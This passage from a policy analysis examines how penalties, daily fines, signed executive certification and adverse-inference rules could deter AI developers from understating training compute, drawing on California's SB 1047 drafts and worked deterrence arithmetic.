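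An earlier draft from June 2024, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), went further by letting courts impose the same percentages for any violation from 2026 onwards. Legislators later restricted these penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threats and removed the criminal penalties. Morgan Lewis (2024), a law firm, understood these changes to reflect input from the technology industry. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed.

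Under the June version, a developer whose training run cost $400 million would have faced a fine of up to $40 million for a first violation and $120 million for a later one. For a gain of $15 million, p* is 38% for a first violation and 13% for a later one. For a gain of $0.4 million, p* is 1% for a first violation, slightly below the estimated probability of a penalty in California. Such a fine could therefore just about deter a developer that wants to avoid paperwork, which the present $1 million maximum cannot. It would also apply to a start-up that has raised billions but sold little, because the fine depends on spending rather than revenue.

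But a fine based on compute gives the developer a second reason to understate its compute. Suppose the $400 million run used 2 × 10^26 operations and the developer reports only 1.2 × 10^26. If the court accepts that figure, the calculated cost falls to $240 million and the maximum fine for any first violation falls from $40 million to $24 million. A turnover-based fine doesn't have this problem, since auditors and tax authorities already check turnover for other reasons.

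The drafters dealt with part of this problem. An earlier text based the fine on the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and the developer could have influenced that figure through its accounts. The June draft instead used the average market price of cloud computing at the time of training. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomed the change as a guard against "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's manipulation of reported project costs. However, the quantity of computing would still have come largely from the developer's records.

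A court could narrow that gap by counting chip-hours instead of operations. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so their invoices would show the quantity directly. The fine would also no longer depend on the utilisation figure, which is the easiest input to misstate. Lawmakers could also set a minimum fine that doesn't depend on compute.

The bill's definition of a covered model had the same weakness. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a newly trained model was covered only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A company with a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could have avoided coverage by assessing the price of its chips a little too low. For newly trained models, the cost test kept the maximum penalty for a first violation at about $10 million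 or more. That minimum did not clearly extend to models made by fine-tuning a covered one, which the bill covered if the fine-tuning itself used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

SB 1047 also addressed developers that train a model in a subsidiary with no assets. It required courts to disregard the corporate structure and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged that structure to unreasonably avoid liability and it would frustrate recovery of the penalty. Without such a rule, a fine of 30% of training costs would not deter a developer whose model belongs to a subsidiary that cannot pay.

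### Daily fines

A daily fine grows for as long as the violation lasts, while the value of a head start fades. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill Senators Schatz and Warner introduced on 24 September, would impose fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If the probability of a penalty is 1.2%, each day a company hides a violation adds $3,000 to its expected fine at the maximum rate. A large Californian company that saves $0.2 million to $0.6 million in its first year gains about $550 to $1,640 a day, so the fine would deter it from the start, even with very weak detection. At the same probability, New York's fine of $1,000 a day would add only $12 a day to the expected fine.

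A developer that gains $15 million from an early release would still hide its model. At the same probability, the expected fine would match that gain only after 5,000 days, or almost 14 years.

Daily fines can also discourage developers from coming forward. A developer that has hidden a model for 300 days owes $75 million if it reports itself. If it stays silent, its expected fine is $0.9 million so far and grows by only $3,000 a day. Without a discount for self-reporting, it will stay silent. An honest company that finds an old error faces the same choice. Lawmakers could avoid this by starting the daily fine only when the developer knew, or should have known, that its figure was wrong, and by cancelling most of the fine for developers that report themselves.

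### Certification by a named executive

A fine on the company may not worry the manager who chooses the figure, so lawmakers could require a senior person to sign the report. SB 1047 required an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, that described how the signing officer had verified compliance. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's release. The June draft required the officer to sign under penalty of perjury, but the final bill dropped this requirement.

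The executive in the earlier example gains a $2 million bonus by lying and faces an expected loss of only $1 million, from a 20% chance of exposure. If the executive must also sign under penalty of perjury, and this adds a 5% chance of a prison sentence that the executive would pay $25 million to avoid, the expected loss rises to $2.25 million. Lying then no longer pays, even though the company's own g and F have not changed.

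A signature also makes it harder to plead ignorance, and it can involve more people, because an executive who has to sign will usually ask the engineers to confirm their inputs in writing. If this raises the number of people who know about a false figure from five to 20, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report rises from 5% to 18%.

The design has to cover developers that claim to be *below* a threshold, since they are the ones with a reason to underreport. The final version of SB 1047 required a statement only from developers of covered models. The June draft is a better precedent, because a developer that claimed an exemption on the grounds that its model lacked hazardous capabilities had to certify the basis for that claim under penalty of perjury. A compute law could similarly require every developer above, say, half the threshold to certify its total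 and the method behind it. A company that now says nothing would then have to either report truthfully or make a false statement that could be proven false.

There is little evidence on how much certification would change behaviour in this field. American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002. Willfully certifying a false report carries up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors have seldom used that penalty. Executives may also protect themselves by collecting signatures from subordinates until nobody feels responsible. If the law punished honest errors, careful executives would sign only the highest plausible estimate, so the penalty should apply only to a figure that the signer did not believe.

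### Adverse inference from missing records

A developer that expects an investigation has a reason not to keep its logs. An adverse inference rule removes that reason by allowing the regulator or court to assume that missing records required by law would have counted against the developer.

Suppose the provider with 5,000 H100 chips claims a utilisation of 38%, which gives 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP. Invoices confirm its chip-hours, but it has deleted the logs. The regulator could assume a utilisation of 60%, near the top of the usual range, and calculate 1.54 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider could rebut this with other evidence, such as test runs or the number of training tokens.

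An adverse inference would help most in cases just above the threshold, where proof is the hardest step. The estimated 1% probability of a penalty in those cases assumed that an investigation finds enough proof 20% of the time. If an adverse inference raised that to 60%, the probability of a penalty would rise to 3%. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion facing the maximum fine, the expected penalty would then rise from €3 million to €9 million, which is more than the cost of compliance work but less than a gain of €15 million.

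The European Commission already uses a milder rule of this type for confidentiality, though not for compute figures. If a company fails to identify or justify its business secrets when asked, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Applying such a rule to fines would be harder, because the Commission has to prove an infringement and EU law protects the presumption of innocence. A court would more readily accept an inference that only decides whether the model's safety duties apply. American federal courts also limit such inferences in civil cases. They generally let a jury assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them.

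An adverse inference also needs a clear rule on which records to keep. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep their safety protocols and test results for as long as the model was available plus five years. A similar rule for compute could list chip-hours, utilisation logs, number formats and token counts. Storing these records costs almost nothing compared with training the model, so an honest developer would rarely lack them. A developer that lost some in a hardware failure could rely on the rest.
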